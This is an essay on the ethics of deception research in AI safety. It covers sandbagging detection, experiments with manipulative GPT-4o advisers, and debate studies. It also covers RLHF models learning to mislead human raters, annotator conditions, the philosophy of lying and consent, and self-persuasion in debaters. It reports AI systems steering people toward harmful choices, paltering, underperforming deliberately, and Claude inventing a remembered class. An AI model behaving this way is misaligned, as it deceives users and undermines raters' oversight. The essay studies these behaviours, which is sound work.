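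Three examiners agree in advance to judge volunteers, some of whom will underperform deliberately. They also agree to learn how many, and which ones, only at the end, and to have the paper report the examiners' accuracy without their names. They then see the answers to the second test, identified by code number, and estimate how likely each volunteer is to be sandbagging. The researcher doesn't tell them that half the volunteers are sandbagging, because an examiner who knew this could simply accuse the 30 lowest scorers. Nobody tells the examiners anything false, and the volunteers never learn the verdicts, so no honest volunteer hears that an expert thought they were sandbagging.

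Before counting the examiners' errors, the researcher compares each volunteer's two scores. The honest group's scores show how much practice or fatigue changes results on a second attempt. Sandbaggers who did no worse than that change would predict shouldn't count as cases the examiners missed. The 89% figure is ambiguous because it may include them.

Suppose all 30 manage it, and a majority of examiners flags 20 of them along with three honest volunteers. The detection rate is 67%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 83%. The false-alarm rate is 10%, with a plausible range of 2% to 27%. A study this small can show that examiners do better than guessing, but not that a detector is reliable enough to certify.

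The even split also makes the examiners' accusations look more reliable than they would be if sandbagging were rare. In the study, 20 of their 23 accusations were right. Among 1,000 test-takers of whom only 50 were sandbagging, the same rates of detection and false accusation would produce about 33 correct accusations and 95 false ones, so roughly three out of four people accused would be innocent.

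After the study, the examiners get the key and a chance to discuss their mistakes. The researcher publishes the error rates, keeps the volunteers' descriptions of their methods for people who design such tests, and marks the 30 low scores in the shared data as deliberate.

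## Judges and annotators exposed to manipulation

The judge in a debate knows that one of the two sides is lying, but others exposed to manipulation get less warning. Some volunteer for a study of AI advice without knowing that the adviser is meant to steer them toward bad choices. Annotators can see misleading outputs that nobody planned, because a model trained on their ratings learns to produce whatever they rate highly.

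Researchers have measured fairly well how far a target's opinion moves within an hour, but hardly any have measured it again the next day. People who rate AI outputs for a living have the most exposure to manipulation, yet these experiments cover them least.

### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI adviser for three everyday decisions. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a habit of blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the adviser for at least ten turns.

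The adviser had three versions, all running on GPT-4o. The first tried to help. The second, a manipulative version, was promised 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and nothing for the good one. The third had the same aim as the second, plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial scenarios, people with the manipulative adviser moved to a harmful option in about 61% of cases. With the helpful adviser, the rate was 28% according to the paper's results section but 36% according to its abstract, so the size of the gap is a little uncertain. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42% with the manipulative adviser and 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics barely changed these rates.

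Between 76% and 87% of participants with a manipulative adviser called it helpful. Nobody asked them directly about ulterior motives, but in the financial scenarios, 13% of those with the basic manipulator and 29% of those with the tactical version mentioned some sign of one. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% of either group did.

The researchers deceived participants by presenting the study as one about personalised AI help with decisions, and they took several precautions. They used imaginary situations and unbranded products. They accepted only adults who reported no current physical or mental illness, because the experience might distress people who were unwell. Immediately afterwards, they explained the study's real purpose, named the best option in each scenario and said why the others could do harm. They also asked participants to report any ill effects to them. The University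 of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved the plan.

Excluding people with health conditions is sensible, but the published rates could be too low for the people excluded, who use AI advisers too. Among the participants admitted, those with lower self-esteem moved to harmful options more often in the financial scenarios, and the people screened out may be even easier to manipulate. The screening also relied on self-reports, so somebody with undiagnosed depression would have passed.

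This study's imaginary scenarios protect participants better in the half about a fitness tracker than in the half about criticism at work. The tracker doesn't exist, so participants can't buy it afterward, but they could still go home and blame themselves for criticism at work.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) reports a larger experiment with 1,035 people. Participants picked an ordinary question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Before and after the discussion, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they believed a related statement, such as that investing more is generally beneficial even when it is risky. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive that served the company behind the assistant, such as making the user dependent on it, and in others it had one meant to serve the user.

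Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief. The average change in belief was 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction, but this is weaker evidence of harm because it includes people whose assistant had no hidden incentive, and the median change was close to zero.

Shen and colleagues treated the study as authorized deception, in which participants agree beforehand that they may be misled. Their consent form was vaguer, warning of "mild persuasive language" and saying that the researchers would withhold some details until the end, which a reader could take to mean an undisclosed hypothesis. The researchers were much franker in the debriefing, where they told participants which hidden incentive their assistant had been given and why, and let them ask questions. They had also kept extreme subjects such as self-harm out of the conversations.

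Both experiments gave some of the manipulators information that participants had supplied in a questionnaire. Sabour and colleagues used a short personality test. The personalised conditions of *The Hidden Puppet Master* used a much broader profile, including people's moral values and life goals. The consent form mentioned the questionnaires but not that the answers would be used this way. Someone who isn't bothered by having received bad investment advice might still mind that a machine used information about their personality to tailor it.

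### Real decisions and real opinions

Other persuasion studies use participants' real decisions instead of imaginary scenarios. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) analysed 255 conversations, most of them with an AI persuader. In 106 of them, the participant brought a real personal decision, which the researchers turned into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." The AI then argued against whichever way the person leaned, and was persuasive.

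These participants had more at stake than a quiz bonus, although the AI had no assigned falsehood to defend and hearing an argument for the other side can help people think. They gave informed consent and could stop at any time, but learned only afterwards that the persuader was an AI. Moore and colleagues leave how long such changes last to later research, so nobody knows whether anyone resigned.

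*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 participants in which people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some spoke to a model told to hold one of those positions, and their opinions moved towards that position, whichever it was. The debriefing covered the study's purpose and the model's instructions, warned that such models can be inaccurate, and pointed to further reading.

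The model with no assigned position also shifted opinions, in the pro-feminist direction. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, participants also made a fair number of moves to harmful options after talking to the helpful adviser. Researchers therefore can't assume that conversations in the comparison condition have no effect, and participants in that condition need the debriefing as well.

### One side or two

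Hearing the opposing side argued makes a large difference to how often a target ends up wrong. The 68 people who judged COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* were split evenly between mainstream and sceptical views. Only AI judges saw the study's climate claims. The human judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as every debater and consultant.

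In 140 of the consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge had abandoned the right answer by the end of about half of these sessions. Judges with mainstream views did so in 60% of their sessions of this kind, and the sceptics in 39%. Across all sessions, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates.

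Judges can also become more confident in a wrong answer they already believed. When mainstream judges were wrong both before and after a consultancy, their confidence rose by 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points for debates.

These claims were about a real disease, COVID-19. One was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalised patients, and another was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those who feel ill. The AI speakers could cite real misinformation from the web, and their instructions put winning above "absolute honesty". The study had ethics approval, but its account of the human experiment describes no debriefing. The researchers may have given one without reporting it. If they didn't, roughly 85 consultancies left somebody with a false belief about COVID-19 in place of a true one, and in about 70 of those the consultant had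 argued for the false one.

### Misleading outputs that nobody ordered

Annotators face a different problem, because a model rewarded for looking right can learn to mislead them without being asked to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on ratings described earlier.) People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

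*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found the same tendency in the wording of answers. Training of this kind led evaluators to give more than 80% of a model's responses the top mark, and it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked. One was paltering, or using true statements to give a false impression, which the New York debaters had to be coached to do well. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 10% and paltering by about 4%.

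Three minutes is not long to check a program, and more patient annotators might do better. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave annotators a much fairer chance. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who had already done a miniature version of the task, so they knew what the work was like. After giving written consent, each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

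For each question, participants gave a first guess, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the system was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

The participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, no better than if they had copied GPT-4. Their research made them more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. Many reasoned that if they had found nothing to contradict an answer, it was probably true. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

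That participant wasn't being lazy. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues say that expert judges or stronger oversight methods might do better, and the model was already old when they published. But the participants had a warning, plenty of time and web access, and still ended up more certain of false answers than before they checked, so a line in a consent form saying that the AI "may be wrong" is unlikely to protect people much.

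### What a target can lose

The most obvious harm is that a participant leaves the study with a false belief. The researchers who tested AI advisers, persuaders and debaters measured belief before and after the session, but they report no check a week later. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI conversations changed people's beliefs for weeks. Those conversations aimed to talk people out of conspiracy theories, but there is no obvious reason why a well-argued falsehood should fade sooner. It is also unclear whether a correction lasts as long as the belief it corrects. The seriousness of the harm depends mostly on the subject, since a false belief about a medicine might hurt someone, unlike one about Lojban grammar.

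Money is the easiest loss to measure. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers, for instance, could lose part of a bonus. Sabour and colleagues avoided this by paying everyone about £8 for the hour, so even participants who chose the worst option every time lost no money. Bonuses depended on the quality of the conversation and on finishing promptly.

Exposure to a manipulative adviser can leave people too trusting or too suspicious. Someone who found the adviser helpful and never learned it was manipulative has a reason to rely on the next one. Someone who does learn the truth may stop believing honest advisers too. Researchers have measured trust during or just after a session, and found, for example, that quiz takers grew more sceptical of an AI persuader that had tried to mislead them. They haven't established whether such changes last after the session. Not all lasting suspicion would be harmful,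 since Recchia and colleagues' participants were not suspicious enough. A useful follow-up would give people a mix of good and bad advice a week later and test whether they can still tell the two apart.

Researchers have done more to guard against distress than to measure it. Screening participants and inviting them to report ill effects are both worthwhile, but someone who feels foolish for having taken bad advice on self-esteem may not write to the people who arranged it. Frantzi and colleagues asked participants how the conversation had felt, which helps, but they asked before the debriefing, so the answers can't capture any distress caused by the debriefing itself.

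Participants may also feel used, which is different from being upset. A person can be calm and still object that researchers fed their personality scores to a machine built to steer them. Shen and colleagues came closest to asking about this. They had participants rate how manipulative the assistant had seemed and then, once they knew its hidden incentive, how morally wrong that incentive was. But someone could condemn the incentive and still approve of the experiment. Asking "Do you mind that we did this to you?" would be more direct and would add only one line to a form.

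### When rating is the job

Volunteers for *The Hidden Puppet Master* spent about 20 minutes on the study, were paid $12 an hour, could leave at any point, and were told the truth at the end. Professional annotators have few of these protections. A model's output can mislead them even though their employer wants accurate ratings and doesn't want to mislead them.

Commercial annotators may not be able to turn down work they can't judge. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on a rule change for contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. They were previously supposed to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate. Under the new guidelines, they could not skip such prompts and had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also struggled with surgery and evidence law, but they had signed up for a study of that problem.

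Annotators also have less time. A rater who worked on Google's AI told the Guardian in 2025 that the time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, during which the rater had to read, check and score about 500 words. Recchia and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for the research alone, which wasn't enough.

The amount of exposure differs even more. Each freelancer in that study saw 12 wrong answers over several weeks. An annotator who spends 15 minutes on each task would complete 32 tasks in an eight-hour day. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, as GPT-4's were, the annotator would see eight wrong answers a day and pass each freelancer's total on the second day. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but developers also give annotators harder questions.

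Nobody has shown how a year of exposure to manipulation affects a person. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, participants became slightly more likely to make the harmful choice the manipulator promoted as the session went on, but the trend was not statistically significant and covered only three scenarios. Annotators might equally become harder to fool with practice. A study could test this by giving new and experienced annotators the same set of misleading answers.

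Financial pressure also makes it hard for annotators to refuse a task or tell a supervisor that it is beyond them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, found that the median wage was $15 an hour and that 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

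Secrecy makes it harder to get help. When the labour rights organisation Equidem interviewed data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), many others would not talk for fear of breaking confidentiality agreements. The same agreements can stop an annotator from asking a friend who is a nurse whether an answer about medication is right. Equidem's report covers pay, pressure and the psychological effects of disturbing material. Researchers have written much less about what data workers come to believe after reading plausible falsehoods all day.

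Debriefing is the hardest protection to carry over to annotation work. Recchia and colleagues knew which of GPT-4's answers were wrong because experts had verified the right ones. A developer often hires annotators because it has no verified answers. It may discover months later that a model had learned to flatter its raters, and by then many of them will have moved to other projects. Those who do find out also learn that their own approval helped train the model to flatter them, an unpleasant discovery that participants in a one-hour study don't face.

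Ethics committees decide whether annotators count as research subjects, but annotators need some protections either way. A team that plants misleading outputs among an annotator's ordinary tasks can say so beforehand. Because it knows which outputs it planted, it can also exclude the annotator's mistakes on them from any performance score and identify them when the batch is finished.

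## Whether an instructed falsehood wrongs anyone

A lie can wrong someone without harming them. If a friend lies to you about last night and you see through it at once, you have lost nothing, but you still have a complaint. You can also harm someone without wronging them, as a boxer usually does when he breaks an opponent's nose. So even if a study harms none of its targets, the researchers may still have to justify asking people to lie.

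The charge rests on four premises:

1. An instructed deceiver states something they believe to be false, intending someone else to believe it.
2. Doing that is lying.
3. Lying is wrong unless something justifies it.
4. Asking someone to do wrong is itself wrong.

If all four premises are true, a researcher who runs such a study acts wrongly unless something about the study justifies the lies. Each premise has some plausibility but is more open to doubt than it first appears.

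### What counts as a lie

Many instructed deceivers never state anything they believe to be false. Some of the New York debaters thought the official answer was wrong, and others misled judges with genuine quotations. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), you lie when you make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Leaving something out or saying something true in order to mislead is not lying. A consultant who showed the judge only the passages that helped their side therefore deceived without lying, while one who knew of evidence for the other side and said the story contained none was lying.

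Sandbagging is harder to classify. Under this definition, you can lie to a person through software but not to the software itself. For instance, you can lie to a bank by entering false answers to its questions at a cash machine. Someone who reports invented symptoms on a concussion test that a doctor will read is lying to the doctor. A deliberately wrong answer to a programming question is less clearly a lie, because it is one only if answering amounts to telling the examiner "this is my best attempt".

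These exemptions should not reassure researchers much. *The Deceiving Game* used a strategic game from experimental economics to compare lies with misleading implications and wordless deception, and its results count against the view, held by many philosophers, that lying is worse than other ways of deceiving. An experiment alone can't settle a moral question, but a judge misled by careful quotation ends up with the same false belief as a judge who heard a plain lie.

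If a participant states a known falsehood and hopes the target will believe it, the traditional definition makes that a lie, but several philosophers disagree. Thomas Carson holds that speakers lie only if they guarantee, openly or implicitly, that a statement is true. He gives the example of two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and expect the same in return. When one says "That is the highest I can go", neither takes it as a guarantee. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, thought that a lie must violate the listener's right to judge freely. Someone who has expressly agreed to hear untruths has given up that right on the matters agreed.

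These three definitions give different answers about familiar practices:

| What someone does | Traditional: the speaker wants the listener to believe it | Carson: the speaker guarantees it | Grotius: it violates the listener's right to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor says "I am dying" on stage | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| A poker player bluffs by saying "I have aces" during a hand | Lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
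| A debater makes a false claim to a judge who knows one side is wrong | Lie | Probably not a lie | Not a lie, if the judge agreed to the rules |
| A lawyer tells a court something the lawyer knows is false | Lie | Lie | Lie |

Most legal advocacy doesn't belong in the last row. A defence lawyer who says that the evidence leaves room for doubt may sincerely think so while also thinking the client guilty, and professional rules generally forbid lawyers to state known falsehoods to a court. The comparison with lawyers therefore supports assigning someone a side, but not letting them make things up. Poker is a closer match, although a silent bet can't be a lie because it isn't a statement. Scholars also disagree about what bluffing is and how it relates to lying, as Horn explains in *Practice to deceive*.

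According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carson's definition seems to imply that a notoriously dishonest person can't lie to people who distrust them. Carson had raised the same objection to Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's definition of lying as a breach of faith, which requires the speaker to think the listener has reason to trust the statement. If Carson's definition does have this result, a researcher could keep a study's falsehoods from counting as lies by recruiting cynical targets. But people who distrust a speaker haven't agreed to be misled. Grotius's test depends on agreement, so it is the better guide to whether a target has a complaint, whether or not the falsehood counts as a lie.

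### The willing target

Most philosophers accept that lying needs a justification, and a few hold that nothing could justify it. Researchers have two possible justifications, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the knowledge gained is worth a few false beliefs. In that case the benefits outweigh the target's complaint, but the researcher still owes them something for it. The second is that, in Grotius's words, "no Wrong is done to him that is willing". The target knew the rules and accepted them, so they have no complaint.

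This second reply is researchers' strongest, but some philosophers think it is confused, because you can't agree to something without knowing what it is. If I tell you it is raining to get your permission to deceive you about that, I can no longer deceive you about it. Strudler (2023) has a good answer in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*. You could agree to let one of the several things I tell you in the next five minutes be false. You would know what you had agreed to without knowing which statement to reject. A debate judge likewise knows that one of two debaters is defending a wrong answer, but not which one.

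Whether anyone has actually consented is a separate question. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, rejects five arguments for judging lies in business negotiations more leniently, including the argument from consent. Strudler concedes that the consent argument fails there, since nothing suggests that car buyers want the dealer to lie. Strudler instead defends lies about the worst price a negotiator would accept, because people who knowingly and voluntarily enter such negotiations assume the risk of being told these lies, as long as it is fair to leave that risk with them. Sherwood (2025), in *An Unreasonable Assumption*, replies that this defense also fails.

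Debate researchers can mostly avoid this dispute because they can ask participants for consent. A judge can sign a form saying that one debater will defend a wrong answer, and the debate still works. If a car dealer asked buyers to sign a form permitting lies, they would probably walk out. Even critics of deception in business allow for exceptions of this kind. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* treats deception as regrettable outside "a few recreational contexts". *The Moral Poker Face* distinguishes poker from everyday life on the grounds that everyone at a poker table knows bluffing is part of the game, while people in everyday life generally have no such understanding.

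Strudler's own discussion shows a problem with appealing to assumption of risk when the warning was vague, which is when the appeal is more tempting. If a factory worker disables a flimsy safety device and gets hurt, courts have sometimes held that the manufacturer should have built a better one, even though the worker knew the danger. A researcher who could easily have written a plainer warning is in the manufacturer's position. A plainer warning may well make targets more suspicious and spoil the measurement, but that defense appeals to the value of the results and doesn't answer the target's complaint.

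A target's agreement covers only what the target understood, so they need to know that the speaker may lie, about what, and for how long. In the New York and OpenAI debates, judges clearly knew the first of these. The quiz takers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", a phrase that could describe either a paid liar or a well-meaning partner who knows no history. Yet the researchers told Claude, the AI persuader, that its partner had fully consented and knew it might be steering them either way. The consent form may have made this plain to quiz takers, but the wording that the researchers quote does not. Many quiz takers were also wrong about who was speaking. Of the 318 who had a human persuader and gave a guess, 161 thought they were talking to an AI.

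### From a science fiction story to a vaccine

The same instruction, to make someone believe a false answer, can be harmless or serious depending on the answer.

The easiest case is a false claim about a made-up story. The New York judges knew the rules and had signed up to argue as well as judge. A judge who lost track of why a fictional spy sold weapons was mistaken only about the fiction. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour whatever their score, so a mistake only lowered their place on a leaderboard. It is hard to see who would have grounds for complaint. Someone who thinks all lying is wrong can still say that the debater acted wrongly, but would struggle to say that the debater wronged the judge.

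A false trivia answer is slightly more serious, because Darwin's ship was real and people may repeat what they learn about it. The more immediate loss was a chance at a bonus. Liu and colleagues gave £10, twice the basic fee, to the 50 most accurate of the roughly 700 quiz takers who had a persuader. The study chose at random which questions called for deception, and one quiz taker with a human persuader faced it on every question. That person competed against people whose partners had mostly helped. They have a fair complaint about the study, but not about the persuader, who followed instructions. Giving everyone five questions with deception and five without would have removed that complaint.

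The persuader who renamed the *Beagle* the *Terrier* also claimed to have read Darwin's letters. The persuader had been assigned to push the wrong answer, but claiming to have read the letters was the persuader's own idea. The target can examine a false argument, but a persuader who invents a credential is asking the target to stop examining and trust them, which is the breach of faith that Chisholm and Feehan thought made lying special. A quiz taker who had accepted that a partner might push wrong answers hadn't obviously accepted that the partner might invent personal experience. Claude did much the same on this question, saying it remembered studying the subject in a history of science class.

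A researcher could forbid participants from making false claims about themselves. Real deceivers make such claims, so the ban would make the experiment less realistic, and it would rule out a study of how credentials mislead people. That study could instead tell targets beforehand that their partner may lie about who they are. An ordinary quiz experiment loses little under the ban.

False health claims are different because believing them can affect what someone does after the study. In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues used an AI model, DeepSeek v3, as the persuader and drew questions from a pool that included some on conspiracy theories and money. One false statement in the pool was that COVID vaccines affect fertility and that someone is covering this up. A quiz taker could therefore meet a persuader instructed to make that claim believable, although no human had to make it. The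 researchers added these subjects because they matter more in everyday life, which makes the results more useful but also makes it more dangerous if a quiz taker believes a falsehood.

The debriefing gave everyone the right answers, but a correction may not last. Quiz takers can accept that risk to their own beliefs, but not on behalf of a child whose vaccination they later put off. People who resist a lie about Darwin might not resist one about vaccines, and finding out is a serious reason to run such a study, provided the targets have agreed to hear falsehoods about health in particular and are corrected immediately. It is a weaker reason to ask a person to tell the lie, unless the study needs a human comparison.

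Finally, a person can tell a falsehood after the permission to tell it has ended. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour Among Thieves* describes a poker hand in which a player nicknamed Mountain Mike called his opponent's last bet. The opponent announced that he had four aces without showing his cards. Mike threw away four twos, and the opponent then revealed a nearly worthless hand. Others had to drag Mike to the floor to keep him from hitting the man. By the casino's rules, the hand wasn't over until someone folded or both players showed their cards. But players treat bluffing as finished once someone calls the final bet, so Mike had stopped expecting lies.

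A persuader who tells a quiz taker, after the answers are in, "honestly, it was the *Terrier*" would be doing the same thing. So would a debater who keeps up the pretence with the judge over lunch. Permission to deceive ends when the target reasonably thinks the game has ended, even if the study's paperwork gives a later time. In New York, everyone saw the right answer as soon as the judge finished, which left little room for confusion. If a study has to hold back the answers for a few days, its deceivers need to know that their permission ended with the session.

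### People outside the room

Judges and quiz takers can agree to the rules, but people who later read the transcripts cannot. Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset for training AI models, and Liu and colleagues put their data online and printed some of the chats in their paper.

Philosophers disagree about whether you can lie to somebody you aren't addressing. On the traditional definition, you can't. Others think you can, and cite cases such as two criminals who know the FBI is tapping their phone and discuss a fake pick-up to mislead the agents. But even on this broader view, a persuader chatting about Darwin hasn't lied to someone who downloads the file next year, because the persuader doesn't intend to deceive that reader. If the reader is misled, the responsibility lies mainly with whoever published the falsehood without marking it. An easy remedy is for researchers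 to attach the speaker's assigned side and the correct answer to every message, instead of keeping them in a separate file that people will lose.

Marking the falsehoods matters more when the reader is a model. On the traditional definition, nobody can lie to a model because it isn't a person, but the model's users are people who haven't consented to anything. A model trained on these transcripts might repeat the false claims or get better at persuading people of other false claims. The first risk is close to nil when the transcripts contain stories about imaginary spies. The second is real but small for a couple of hundred sessions, and the same transcripts can help train models to notice dishonest arguments. The balance of risk and benefit would look worse for a large collection of polished falsehoods about vaccines.

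The people a falsehood is about also take no part in the experiment. Another false statement in Liu and colleagues' pool was that the CIA installed Kim Jong-Un as leader of North Korea. Using that statement in a quiz won't ruin Kim's reputation, but a falsehood about a private person might ruin theirs. The target's agreement to hear lies doesn't protect the person being lied about, so researchers should keep identifiable private people out of the assigned answers.

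### The reluctant liar and the person who asked

The points made so far about willing targets don't answer a participant who objects to saying anything they believe is false. Thomas Aquinas held that a lie told as a joke is still a lie, and some people feel the same about a lie told in a game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers don't defend the view that every untruthful statement is a lie, but a participant may still sincerely hold it. This participant may agree that the judge has no complaint. A researcher who pressures them into saying the falsehood still wrongs them, even if the falsehood wrongs nobody else.

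Competitive debaters will find this scruple excessive, because they learn by arguing assigned sides. In 1954 several American colleges refused to let their teams debate whether the United States should recognise Communist China. The Harvard Crimson's *Debating Danger* (1954) called the refusal "inexcusable" and said it showed "an actual freezing of thought". That criticism was fair because the colleges were choosing for their students, but it is less fair to one person who would rather not argue an assigned side. A student can also argue for recognising a government without stating a known falsehood.

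Even professional advocates claim some freedom to refuse. The Harvard Crimson's *Panelists Clash Over Duties of a Lawyer* reports that the trial lawyer Louis Nizer told a Harvard Law School forum he couldn't represent someone whose politics he found despicable. A crowd worker on a £5 fee should have at least as much freedom, which means being able to decline without penalty. Whether practice at lying changes the people who do agree is a separate, empirical question.

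That leaves the premise about asking. If the falsehood wrongs nobody and the participant is willing, the researcher hasn't asked for anything wrong. If it wrongs the target, the researcher shares the blame, even though most economists would not call the study deceptive if the researchers themselves told no lies. The participant who deceives is also to blame, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same act.

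The researcher often bears more of the responsibility, because instructed deceivers can't check what their targets have been told. Suppose a researcher assures a persuader that the quiz taker has agreed to hear lies. If that is false, the persuader has acted in good faith and the researcher has wronged them both. Claude received this kind of assurance in the quiz experiment, and the human persuaders may have too.

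Participants are responsible for what they add, such as the Darwin letters. But the researchers offered £10 bonuses to the 50 most persuasive people and report no limits on what they could say. Anyone who pays for persuasion without setting limits should expect some people to make things up. The researchers could have told persuaders they could give any reason for the wrong answer, as long as they didn't lie about themselves or about what the quiz taker had agreed to.

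## What practising persuasive falsehood does to the person who does it

Deceiving someone in a study can change the participant who does it, even if both people consented and nobody was wronged. Participants might start to believe what they argued, or remember the truth less well. They might find the next lie easier, feel bad about having lied, or get better at misleading people and keep doing it outside the study. Psychologists have some evidence on each of these effects, but most of it comes from people who lied in a single session. Alignment researchers sometimes ask for much more, as with the New York debaters, who continued for about six months.

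How far the evidence applies to a debater depends partly on whether the people studied chose to lie and whether their listeners expected it. The most worrying findings concern people who chose to lie, as someone who cheats for a bonus does, and whose listeners suspected nothing. The New York debaters argued for falsehoods that researchers had assigned them, and their judges knew it was a debate and expected one side to be wrong.

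### Believing your own case

In the classic experiment, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), the participants who lied believed they were really deceiving someone. 71 male Stanford students spent an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then told most of them that an assistant hadn't turned up, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student, who was actually an undergraduate hired to play the part, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards an interviewer, supposedly from a separate project, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who hadn't lied averaged −0.45, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35.

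The result became a textbook case for cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs clash and change one of them to relieve it. On this account, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 wasn't, so the students who were paid $1 decided that the peg task had been quite interesting. But the analysis covered only 20 people in each group.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory on a much larger scale, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Like most later dissonance studies, it varied choice instead of payment. Students wrote arguments for a policy they disliked, nearly always a rise in tuition fees. Experimenters reminded some that they could refuse and simply told others to write. A comparison group wrote about other policies.

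Arguing for higher fees, against their own view, moved students towards the policy by about half a point more on a nine-point scale than not arguing, or 0.3 standard deviations. Students who felt free to refuse moved 1.00 point and those who were simply told to write moved 0.97, while the comparison group moved 0.47. Dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds most, but the two writing groups differed by only 0.03 points. The students still opposed higher fees afterwards, rating them at only about 2.6 out of 9.

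The null result on choice is good news for debate researchers, because reminding participants that they can decline shouldn't make them more likely to believe what they go on to argue. The replication didn't vary payment, though, so the evidence that small fees change minds more than large ones still comes from much smaller studies.

The students may simply have persuaded themselves while thinking up reasons. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier experiments in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who heard the speech or read it aloud. If so, a debater who writes their own arguments is at more risk than a persuader who delivers a script. The theoretical argument continues, and members of the replication team answered commentaries on their work in *When replication fails* (2024).

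*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and debaters get 15 minutes to prepare. The debaters were experienced and knew that their side had been chosen by chance. Yet by the time they stood up to speak, the two sides' beliefs about facts relevant to the motion already differed by 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. They also differed by 6 points over which side would win the same debate in other rooms. Their donations to related charities barely differed.

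After an hour of hearing the other side in the debate, the gap was still about 5 points on the facts and 8 on who would win. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 didn't clearly help. The more experienced debaters showed a gap of about 4 points on the facts, compared with 10 for the less experienced, but they were just as overconfident about their side. Experience may not have caused the smaller gap, because people who fool themselves easily might give up debating sooner.

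The effects on beliefs were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was only a fifth of what laboratory studies typically report. But when the researchers repeated the factual questions on the second day of two tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate gap remained.

Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores from the adjudicators. A researcher who follows Irving and Askell's suggestion to let debaters practise and keep the ones who win may therefore partly be selecting people who are good at convincing themselves.

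Tournament motions can be reasonably argued from either side, but alignment debates often have only one defensible side. A debater who has just read that the spy wanted scapegoats can't easily persuade themselves otherwise. So I expect an hour of dishonest debating to shift debaters' beliefs slightly toward the side they argued when the evidence is mixed, and hardly at all when the answer is plain.

 

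The tilt could still be there the next day, but these studies didn't follow anyone for a week.

Six months of debating doesn't necessarily increase a debater's bias toward the side they argue, because each debate is about a new story and debaters keep changing sides. Someone who spent six months arguing that vaccines cause infertility would be defending the same claim every time, and the essay and tournament results can't rule out a larger change in that person's beliefs.

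Some of the debaters' doubts about the official answers in the New York data could be self-persuasion, and the data may allow a rough test of this. If debaters who had argued against the official answer doubted it more often than those who had argued for it, the difference would show how much of the doubt was self-persuasion.

### Remembering the invention

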